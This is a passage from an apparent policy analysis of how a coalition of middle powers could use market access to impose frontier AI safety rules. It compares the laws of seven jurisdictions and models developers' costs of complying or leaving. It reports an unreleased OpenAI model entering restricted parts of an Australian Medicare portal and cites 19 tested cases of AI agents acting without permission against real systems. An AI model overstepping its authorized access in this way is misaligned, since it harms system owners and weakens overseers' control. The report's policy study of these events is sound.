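| Britain | 3.4% | $680 million |
| Canada | 1.9% | $380 million |
| Brazil | 1.9% | $380 million |
| South Korea | 1.6% | $320 million |
| Australia | 1.6% | $320 million |
| **All seven** | **32.1%** | **$6.4 billion** |

The seven members produce nearly a third of world output at market exchange rates, or a little over a quarter after adjusting for local prices. The EU accounts for more than half of their total. Brazil's profit figure is probably too high, since its companies spend less on expensive software than its output suggests.

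But the total could be too low. Dina (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers. If these are American software companies that build Claude into their own products, some revenue that looks American depends on users in Europe and Asia. Partners such as Amazon and Google also handled about 47 percent of sales in 2025, and they have large businesses of their own to protect in the members' markets.

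Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but leaving Canada or Japan could still cost it money. It would lose the revenue from customers there, while much of its spending, such as on training models, would continue.

### A worked example

Suppose the members require outside experts to test every new model for twelve weeks before release. The costs in this example are invented. Tests and staff cost the developer $300 million a year. Across all the models it releases in a year, each week of delay costs it a total of $100 million in the seven members' markets and $400 million in the rest of the world. A separate release schedule for the members costs $200 million.

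If all seven adopt the rule and the developer complies only in their markets, it keeps $4.7 billion, which is $6.4 billion minus $300 million for tests, $1.2 billion for delay and $200 million for the separate schedule. The other results are calculated the same way, with the cost of a local delay scaled to the size of the market.

| Who adopts the rule | Leave | Comply in those markets only | Comply everywhere |
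|---|---|---|---|
| Canada alone | 0 | −$0.2 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| EU alone | 0 | $2.4 billion | −$2.7 billion |
| All seven | 0 | $4.7 billion | $0.1 billion |

The developer would leave the Canadian market if Canada acted alone, but it would stay in the members' markets if all seven acted together. The EU could also keep the developer without any partners. In both cases, the developer would release each model immediately in the United States and twelve weeks later in the members' markets. The delay would give the members' citizens some protection from local misuse, but the untested model would still be running everywhere else, where it could help someone attack a computer network in Europe.

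The partners make a real difference only if the members rule out local compliance, which they could do by refusing any model that its developer had released elsewhere before testing. If the EU did this alone, the developer would leave the European market, because complying everywhere would cost it $2.7 billion more than that market is worth. It would stay if all seven members did the same, but would gain only $100 million by staying. If the tests took thirteen weeks instead of twelve, it would lose $400 million by staying and would leave all seven markets.

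On these figures, the EU alone could insist on six weeks of testing worldwide, and together with its six partners it could insist on twelve. The partners without the EU could insist on five weeks.

Growth has changed this calculation quickly. The seven members would have brought in about $860 million a year in sales at Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and nearly $13 billion at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The cost of staff and paperwork rises much more slowly. Even Australia is now worth slightly more than the example's $300 million, so a rule that mostly requires reports may not need a coalition. Growth helps the members much less with rules that delay a model's release, because the cost of delay rises with sales.

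A shortage of computing power currently weakens the members' position. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computers rented at short notice, which cost far more than those it books years ahead (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer in this situation could give up some foreign customers, cancel its most expensive rentals and lose less profit than the table assumes.

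If demand slowed, the shortage of computing would become a surplus. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. When its commitments stood at $518 billion, it reported that about 80 percent of them either could not be cancelled or required payment regardless of usage. A developer that has to pay for idle machines would save little by leaving a market, so it would lose almost the full value of its sales there.

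A developer's decision also depends on its rivals. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. If every developer waited twelve weeks, none would fall behind the others. But a developer that left the coalition's markets could release its models twelve weeks earlier in the United States and win American customers from those that stayed. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster. Companies list almost every conceivable risk when they warn investors, so this is weak evidence that it will happen.

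### Staying and paying the fine

A developer could also stay in the market and break the rule. The AI Act limits fines to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, which is a poor guide to what a company growing as fast as Anthropic can afford. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2026, the fine could be at most about $138 million, less than half the cost of complying in the example. The limit will rise to at least $1 billion in 2027, because Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Alphabet's limit was already more than $10 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of $350 billion.

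The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Even a developer that treats fines as a business expense would have to take that threat seriously, provided it believed the Commission would issue such an order.

### Whether a safety rule can stop at the border

The example assumes that a separate release schedule is cheap. Writers disagree about whether the same is true of many other duties, and two whom Schwab and colleagues cite reach nearly opposite conclusions.

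Christoph (2026) argues that companies can vary their AI compliance by market much more easily than they could vary their compliance with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect consent and that process and store data. After that, running a weaker system in other countries made no economic sense. An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers the legal minimum. The second set of documents costs little because the model, which is the expensive part, already exists.

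Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the whole model, not to the products built on it. Since customizing a model for each market is expensive, developers that sign the code would follow it worldwide. Christoph partly agrees. He makes an exception for frontier models, where a duty to reduce risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. But he thinks EU requirements could shape practice only if the EU specifies them early enough.

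Anthropic's products suggest that even frontier safety measures can be easier to separate than Iradukunda implies. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable widely and restricts Mythos to trusted programs in cybersecurity and the life sciences. If a developer can vary safeguards by customer, it can probably vary them by country too. It could then follow rules about filters, account checks and refusals only in the countries that impose them.

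A developer can't always tell which users a rule covers. The American directive of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to Brookings, it could not verify nationality in real time. A rule based on location would have been much easier to apply only to the users it covered, since websites routinely estimate a visitor's country.

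Other duties are hard to confine to one market for more basic reasons. Protecting a model from theft, like removing material from its training data, has effects everywhere. A copy stolen from a data center in Virginia can do the same damage in Europe as one stolen in Frankfurt. Testing duties may also influence a developer's conduct worldwide, even when the law requires only a local report. If a European test showed that a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer could legally fix only the European version, but lawyers in a later American lawsuit would ask why it had left the American one alone.

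When a coalition writes its rules, it has some choice over whether developers can comply in its market alone or must change their models everywhere. Duties on security, training and testing are the most promising way to change a model everywhere. They are also likely to provoke the most resistance, because they apply to work done in another country.

Members would need a way to check what a developer was selling outside their borders. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that uses cryptography to show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's parameters. In principle, such a tool could help confirm that customers in Toronto and Texas were using the same tested model. Anthropic has no plans to deploy it, and it would not detect whether the same model was being used with different filters.

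### What companies have withheld so far

Technology companies have rarely left a whole market over a rule. More often, they have held back a single product, which costs them less and is easy to reverse.

In May 2023 Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in 180 countries and territories, but not to those in the EU or Canada. Ireland's data-protection regulator, which supervises Google for the EU, said in June that it had not received the privacy assessment it needed. Google launched Bard in the EU in July with some additional privacy controls. Canadians waited until February 2024, through a dispute over a law that made large platforms pay for news and for some time after it. Canada, the smaller market, got Bard much later, as weighing market size against the cost of complying would predict, although the two legal disputes were different.

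Apple announced in June 2024 that it would keep its new AI features off European iPhones that year, blaming the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The features arrived in spring 2025, about five months after their American release. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts, and released a more limited version in March 2025.

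These cases resemble local compliance in the worked example, with a delay of several months and a few changes for Europeans. They are imperfect evidence about frontier safety because the rules concerned privacy and competition. Companies also benefit from blaming a regulator for a delay that has other causes, because doing so excuses the delay and pressures the regulator.

Companies have held out longer against individual middle powers when little money was at stake. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia over a bill to make platforms pay publishers, and restored it about a week later after the government softened the bill. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Meta blocked news there that August and had not restored it two years later. News was a small part of what people did on Facebook, so Meta could drop it and keep its Canadian advertising.

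Meta probably also wanted to discourage other countries from copying Australia, a motive the calculation above doesn't include. A developer may leave a market that would still be profitable after compliance in order to stop a costly rule from spreading. It has less reason to do this against a coalition, because many of the countries it would want to discourage have already joined.

### What members lose if a developer leaves

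Exclusion would also hurt the coalition's members, and developers know this. In politics, the problem appears as Reynolds's fear of losing the best models.

The size of the loss depends mostly on how many developers leave. If only Anthropic left, many businesses could move their work to OpenAI or Google, losing only the difference in quality and the cost of switching. If all three left, no American company would offer a close substitute. Competition makes it unlikely that all three would choose to leave, but their home government could order them all out at once.

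Italy offers limited evidence of how losing one AI product affects a country. In March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Internet searches and network data showed that many Italians had turned to tools that got around the block.

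The quick recovery is partly good news for a coalition because the damage was brief, but people who evade a block also weaken it as a punishment. The result may also understate the harm a cut-off would do today, because programmers in early 2023 mostly asked ChatGPT for help with pieces of code, whereas models now carry out whole tasks inside companies' own systems. Anthropic's existing business customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, and Sacra reports that Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

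Financially, the members could bear losing one developer more easily than the developer could bear losing them. They pay Anthropic roughly $13 billion a year on the estimate above, or about 0.03 percent of their combined output. The models are worth more to customers than their price, but even if they were worth ten times what the members pay, the loss would equal only about a third of one percent of output. Anthropic would lose nearly a fifth of its revenue. It could hold out for some time, because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, though it owes almost $70 billion for computing and leases within a year.

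The politics are less favorable to the members. Exclusion would hurt banks, hospitals and software companies, which would complain at once. The benefit is a somewhat lower chance of a disaster, which nobody can see and which non-members share without giving anything up. A government facing an election may therefore give in long before the company does.

Members could make their threat more credible by barring only a developer's next model and letting customers keep the one they already use. Members would then lose only an improvement, while the developer would gradually lose sales as its older model fell behind its competitors' new ones. The developer could retaliate by withdrawing the older model too, but then the developer, rather than the members, would have cut off the hospitals that use it.

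### Open-weight models

Exclusion does little harm to a developer that earns almost nothing in the members' markets. Its *P* is close to zero, so even a rule that costs little to follow gives it a reason to leave. Many developers of open-weight models are in this position, including several of the leading Chinese ones, and their models remain available after the developers leave.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Customers can use it without dealing with Moonshot, because independent companies can run it on their own machines. Fireworks, an American company, offers the model on servers in the United States. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built one of its models on an earlier version of Kimi, so a European programmer can depend on a Chinese model without visiting a Chinese website.

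Italy ran into the same limit when it blocked the chatbot of another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in January 2025. Anyone could still download the model behind the chatbot, and Microsoft had just begun offering it through its cloud service. A developer's own restrictions are not much more effective. In September 2024 Meta released open-weight models that could interpret images, under a license that gave no rights to companies based in the EU, but European customers could still use products that others had built with the models.

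Open-weight models also affect the coalition's bargaining with American developers. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models are available at very low marginal cost, and it suggests keeping open-weight models as a fallback in case governments or companies restrict access to others. A good fallback makes excluding a developer less harmful to the coalition's members, so their threat to do it is more believable. It also reduces what American developers can charge in those markets, so they have less to lose by leaving. And if a coalition excluded OpenAI for skipping a safety test, its companies might switch to a model whose developer had never agreed to take one.

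The largest open-weight models are easier to regulate than smaller ones because most users need a commercial host to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would occupy about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Hosts are easier to hold to rules because they have addresses, bank accounts and often other products to sell. Members could require hosts to offer only models that had passed the common tests, and require banks or hospitals to buy only from such hosts. This would bring legitimate business use under the rules, but it would not stop a criminal group from running the model on rented servers abroad or using a smaller open-weight model that fits on a single machine.

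## Whether the members' laws require the same things

Pooling works best when one set of tests and reports satisfies every member. The seven likely members are far from that. Their laws rarely conflict, but most members have no requirements for frontier developers yet. Only the EU and South Korea have laws in force whose duties depend on a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it. Australia plans to adopt such a law, and Britain has considered a narrower power.

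### What twenty governments have written down

The best evidence on this comes from the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues. They searched for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries: the other six likely members, France, Germany, Switzerland, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. They chose the countries for regional spread and because the team could read their languages, so the percentages describe these 20 jurisdictions, not middle powers in general.

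They included laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, but only those that dealt with general-purpose AI or with a danger specific to it, such as loss of human control. They left out defense, court rulings and companies' own promises. In the 101 documents that qualified, they looked for provisions in four areas, which follow a possible harm from before a model's release until after something has gone wrong:

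- systemic risk assessment, meaning who must look for dangers to a whole sector or society
- evaluation and verification, meaning who must test a model or check the claims made about it
- prohibitions and monitoring, meaning what is forbidden and who watches for breaches
- serious incident reporting, meaning who must tell the authorities about grave harm

A blank in a survey like this can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked properly. Schwab and colleagues therefore recorded a "confirmed absence" only after completing a set search of a country's official sources. They marked unfinished searches as uncertain, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The team found 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. They used an AI model to propose codes for most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Nobody on the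 team was fluent in Korean, which is a minor weakness because South Korea's law is important to the comparison.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. (The paper also gives the figure as fifteen, apparently because Germany reaches three areas only when EU law is counted.) South Africa has no provisions. But only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those.

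The gap is clearest in testing. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation. Six are binding, and only two of those six require a developer to do anything. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. But the researchers also conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. That conclusion seems right, because Article 30 tells companies to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI, such as medical systems, certified before they offer it, and a company that tried and failed would probably have complied.

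Governments have also said very little about what counts as passing a test. Most provisions name a type of test without setting a benchmark or a failing score, and 90 of the 136 let organizations assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have an official body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. Only one addresses help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, none addresses the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and none takes effect at a set level of capability. Incident reporting is the least covered area, with 27 provisions and 78 confirmed absences. Outside the EU, no binding rule requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

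Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions have already made the move that Leicht recommends, because most of their rules apply to those who use AI, buy it or run online platforms. They admit that they built their four areas partly from EU law, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than they otherwise might. A rule's legal form also doesn't always show whether companies will follow it. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey." That may be true of firms that depend on the ministry's goodwill, but it is less clear that a developer in California would read it that way.

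### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider that used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

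The Act leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The dangers listed in the chapter include major accidents, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. A developer has two to 15 days to make an initial report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

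Twenty-six companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either.

Signing the code gives companies only limited legal protection. According to Schwab and colleagues, a provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but only formal technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus package amended the Act to remove the Commission's power to make a code binding on the whole industry. The code's safety rules, the most detailed in any of the twenty jurisdictions, therefore apply only to companies that chose to sign it.

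Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's own duties against these providers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines. It appears not to have fined anyone in the first four months, but that is little evidence of how it will enforce the Act, since it took 13 months to fine Apple and Meta after opening cases against them under the Digital Markets Act. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, so any early case would probably concern a newer model.

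A lack of expertise may be a harder limit. The Commission has committed to funding an EU capacity for evaluating models by 2027, but for now it pays outside organizations for help. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, advises the AI Office on measuring loss-of-control risk under one of five contracts, each covering a different danger. Iradukunda expects the code to shape models worldwide but considers the office under-resourced and thinks companies may end up leading the code's implementation.

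The Digital Omnibus also moved the start of the Act's high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028. The Omnibus did not delay the frontier duties, and it simplified one of them, because some providers now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities.

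### The Medicare breach and Australia's plan

Until this year, Australia had no plan for a law of this kind. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes an approach that relies on existing laws, adds targeted ones where needed, and makes every organization responsible for the harm its own AI causes. An incident with an OpenAI model quickly changed that approach.

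On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI research model entered restricted parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's health programs. The model had been researching the cost of public healthcare, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day. Albanese told the public two weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to show that there were also delays within the Australian government.

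OpenAI and Albanese disagree about what the model did. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese says it also wrote files to a government server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither has found evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. The known damage is small, and the main complaint is that a foreign company knew about an intrusion into a government system for weeks or months without having to tell anyone. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee and described new security measures (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

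The prime minister's department reviewed the incident with the country's cyber security and AI safety bodies. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10 but did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The third recommendation asks the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting," including of "misaligned behaviour." Others raise the possibility of making it a crime to fail to prevent such an incident and, as Xinhua reported, of criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. The government has agreed only to consider these changes.

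The reporting recommendation is broader than anything in the mapping. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty anywhere to report a near miss, in which a model misbehaves without causing serious harm. Even the EU's rule might not have covered the Medicare case. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or violated rights, and an unreleased model that reads aggregate statistics may cause none of them. The Code of Practice comes closer because it sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company could dispute whether this one was serious.

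On the same day Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier developers that operate in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them. A developer would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from its models
- tell the government about cyber incidents
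- allow independent assessment of its models
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as standards change with the technology

The EU's rules cover much of what Australia's do and came first, although Albanese called Australia "a first mover." This overlap helps a coalition, since a company that already follows the European code would have little new to write. Australia's main addition is the duty to allow independent assessment. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model but does not require developers to bring in outside testers. The code does require outside testers, but with exceptions.

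Australia's regulator does not exist yet, and the government has promised "significant" penalties without giving a figure. It defines frontier companies only as developers of the most technologically advanced models and has set no date for introducing the legislation (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). The government plans to include the duties in a wider bill on data centers and copyright, which Albanese said in July he expected to pass early in 2027. The regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would supply the technical expertise (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). If the bill gives the regulator power to act on the institute's findings, Australia would be the first likely coalition member outside the EU to connect a regulator and a safety institute in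 this way.

OpenAI has offered to work with the government on drafting the law. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supports the standards but thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia becomes part of the frontier AI supply chain. She wants developers to train models there and considers copyright licensing the first obstacle. Hosting training would give Australia more control over how companies make models than a market-access condition does. But Albanese promised in July that no company would train on Australian creative work without the artist's control, and developers can train in countries that ask for less.

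### Britain's clause

Britain has more documents on general-purpose AI than most of the twenty jurisdictions, but it places no binding duty on the companies that make the models. All 12 of its binding provisions are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, which apply to online platforms and to crimes such as making sexual images of children.

In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would go further. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run their own tests and penalize those that refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data center relied on its model. Smith reads this as including developers of open-weight models, even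 though they may never have dealt with the companies that use them.

Unlike a standing duty, a power like this would require a developer to run a test only when ministers asked. It would still be the first British power of its kind. It is also hard to reconcile with the government's public position. At the Labour Party conference in late September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." A Commons committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on November 18, and on December 6 Reynolds rejected a national law on frontier AI. A clause about critical suppliers lets ministers gain some power over developers while denying that they are regulating AI in general.

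Smith opposes the clause partly because she thinks regulation already slows Britain's access to new models. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no binding duties on model developers, so the delays there must have had other causes, perhaps privacy law or a preference for launching at home first. The AI Act can account for only part of the four-point difference, since the EU also has stricter competition rules for large platforms.

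Narayan also argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centers to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thinks Narayan overstated the law. Training on unlicensed work exposes a developer to lawsuits from copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Whether the law applies also depends on where training takes place. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any had happened in Britain.

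The AI Security Institute remains the strongest part of the British system. In July 2026 it reported 19 cases, across ten rounds of testing, in which AI agents acted without permission against real systems or people. It can publish such findings and discuss them with the developer, but it has no power to order a change.

### South Korea, Japan, Canada and Brazil

Apart from EU members, South Korea is the only country in the mapping with binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that were trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, are at the state of the art, and pose severe enough risks. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to incidents. The law does not name any catastrophic danger, such as loss of control,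 or create a channel for reporting serious incidents. In the summer, the government was consulting on further rules for the most powerful models, which may fill part of that gap.

The maximum fine in Korea is only 30 million won, about $20,000, which Anthropic takes in roughly every ten seconds. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. But it can order a company to stop or correct a violation, which may matter more to a developer with Korean customers.

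Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and requires companies to cooperate with government policy, but it contains no penalties. Japan's more demanding rules are in a 2026 guideline for public purchasing, which applies only to companies that sell generative AI to the government. Those companies must complete check sheets, pass a verification step and repeat the verification after a major update.

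Canada has no general AI statute. Its last attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the voluntary code from 2023 has little effect because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help businesses commercialize AI. Canada is expanding its safety institute, however, so it could contribute to joint testing well before it has any requirements to enforce against developers.

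Brazil shows why counting rules can be a poor way to compare countries' laws. It has 18 binding provisions, second only to the EU, but they govern how courts use AI, what campaigns may do with synthetic media, and certain crimes. The country's general AI bill would require providers to assess risks, evaluate models and report incidents, with fines of up to 50 million reais or 2 percent of the company's Brazilian revenue. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but at the end of July 2026 it was still in committee in the lower house.

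The table sets out the seven regimes. The rows for Japan, Canada and Brazil are based largely on the mapping, which is current as of July 30, 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Models covered | Duties on developers | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with the Code of Practice | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Evaluate, reduce risk, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
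| South Korea | AI Framework Act and its decree | At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus two other conditions | Assess and reduce risk, prepare for incidents | 30 million won | In force since January 2026; fines on hold for at least a year |
| Australia | Planned AI standards law | "Most technologically advanced" models | The six duties above | "Significant" | Announced November 2026 |
| Britain | Clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Models that critical services rely on | Accept inspection, run tests on request | Sanctions | Proposed October 2026 |
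| Brazil | General AI bill | AI systems generally, including general-purpose AI | Assess risk, evaluate, report incidents | 50 million reais or 2% of Brazilian revenue | Not passed |
| Japan | AI promotion law and purchasing guideline | Generative AI sold to the government | Testing and verification, for sellers only | Loss of the contract | In use |
| Canada | Voluntary code | Advanced generative AI | None that bind | None | In use since 2023 |

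### One new model in seven jurisdictions

Suppose an American developer that has signed the EU's code trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and releases it in all seven markets in December 2026, through its own chatbot and as a service for other companies. Privacy and consumer law apply in all of them. Beyond that, the developer has the following to do:

- In the EU, it notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which may be long before release. It evaluates the model, reduces the risks, secures it and prepares the documentation. It also appoints a representative in the EU, publishes a summary of its training data, and sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model.
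- In South Korea, it works out whether the model meets all three conditions. If so, it assesses the risks and submits the results to the science ministry. It also tells users that they are dealing with AI and, if it is large enough, appoints a local representative.
- In Australia, it assesses whether its chatbot could produce material such as child sexual abuse imagery, under an online-safety standard from 2024. That standard applies to it as the operator of an internet service. The six new duties do not apply yet.
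- In Britain, it can offer the AI Security Institute early access. No law makes it do so, though the Online Safety Act may cover some features of the chatbot.
- In Japan, it completes the government's checks only if it wants to sell to ministries.
- In Canada, it can sign the voluntary code.
- In Brazil, it has no safety duties as the model's developer. A court that used the model would have to report a serious problem within 72 hours, and a campaign would have to follow the election rules on synthetic material.

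The developer therefore prepares one thorough safety file for the EU and probably reuses much of it in South Korea, though nobody has established how much it can reuse. Schwab and colleagues leave the compatibility of the two laws to later research but suspect that the different thresholds will cause problems. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would face the EU's full set of duties but fall outside South Korea's strictest class.

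This lowers the earlier estimate of what a coalition could put at stake, which valued the seven members' markets at an illustrative $6.4 billion a year in profit to Anthropic. The EU and South Korea, where a frontier law is already in force, account for $3.9 billion of that, nearly all of it from the EU. Australia's law would add about $300 million. The remaining $2.2 billion comes from Britain, Japan, Canada and Brazil. It gives the coalition no extra leverage unless those countries pass new laws, because a developer can keep its customers there without meeting any common rule.

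### What members could align first

Incident reporting looks like the easiest place to start. Australia is about to write its rule, South Korea was consulting on one for powerful models, and the EU already has one that the other two can copy. A shared form also takes developers little work, and regulators can adopt it without agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release.

Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if a company fails to report. Only three provisions in their collection state both a deadline and a consequence. The EU's duty on frontier providers does not, because the Act requires reports "without undue delay" and the precise deadlines are in the voluntary code. Australia could improve on this by writing the code's deadlines into law and extending the trigger to misaligned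 behavior. The EU and South Korea could then accept the same report.

Members could also combine the reports they receive. Every reporting rule in the mapping requires an organization to report on its own product, and no country has a body responsible for comparing failures across developers. If three companies' agents broke into government websites in three countries, each government might treat its own case as an isolated accident. A joint office could notice the pattern even if it had no power over the companies. Even members with no AI law, such as Canada, could send it information. The OECD has already proposed 29 items for a common report.

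Safety frameworks would be almost as easy to align, since the European code and the Australian plan both call for one and most leading developers already publish one. A shared requirement would therefore change little, except at companies that have refused to write a framework or have written a vague one.

Members could work around the difference between the two computing thresholds. Any model above South Korea's threshold is also above the EU's, so members could apply their common rules from 10<sup>26</sup> operations upward and leave the EU to cover smaller models alone. Australia could adopt the higher threshold in its own law. A fixed threshold will become outdated as developers find ways to get more capability from less computing, so members would also need the power to add particular models by name, which the EU and South Korea both have.

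Common tests would take longer, because regulators first have to decide what a good result is. One promising candidate is human uplift testing, which measures how much a model helps someone do harm beyond what they could manage without it. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only two documents, the European code and the British institute's description of its methods. The EU and Britain could try recognizing each other's results on that test before attempting more. The Commission could act on a bad result, but the British institute could only report it unless Parliament gave a British body the power to act.

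Prohibitions differ much more. In the mapping, rules about loss of control take four forms. Instruments in the Emirates forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people, New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and the ability to shut systems down, India calls for human approval of critical actions, and the European code directs developers not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable. Each has a different trigger, so a company could satisfy one without knowing whether it satisfied the others.

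Christoph, who doubts that the AI Act will have much influence abroad, warns that companies facing vague rules build their own interim systems for each country, which then become expensive to unify. Australia's bill is the best chance to avoid that in the near future, because its drafters can still easily adopt the EU's forms and definitions. Once developers have paid for separate reporting systems for the EU, South Korea and Australia, they may prefer to keep the differences.

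## Whether a coalition holds together under outside pressure

After members align their laws, they have to keep them, but Washington can offer a government lower tariffs or better access to models for dropping its rule. A member defects when it leaves the coalition or weakens the coalition's rules in return for such a separate advantage. Economists have studied this problem most closely in climate agreements, where a country can also stay out and still benefit from what the members do.

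### Why agreements tend to be small or shallow

No court can force a government to remain in a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if every member is better off inside it. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. In a 1994 paper and his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett showed that self-enforcing agreements tend to have either few members, or many members who achieve little more than they would have without the agreement.

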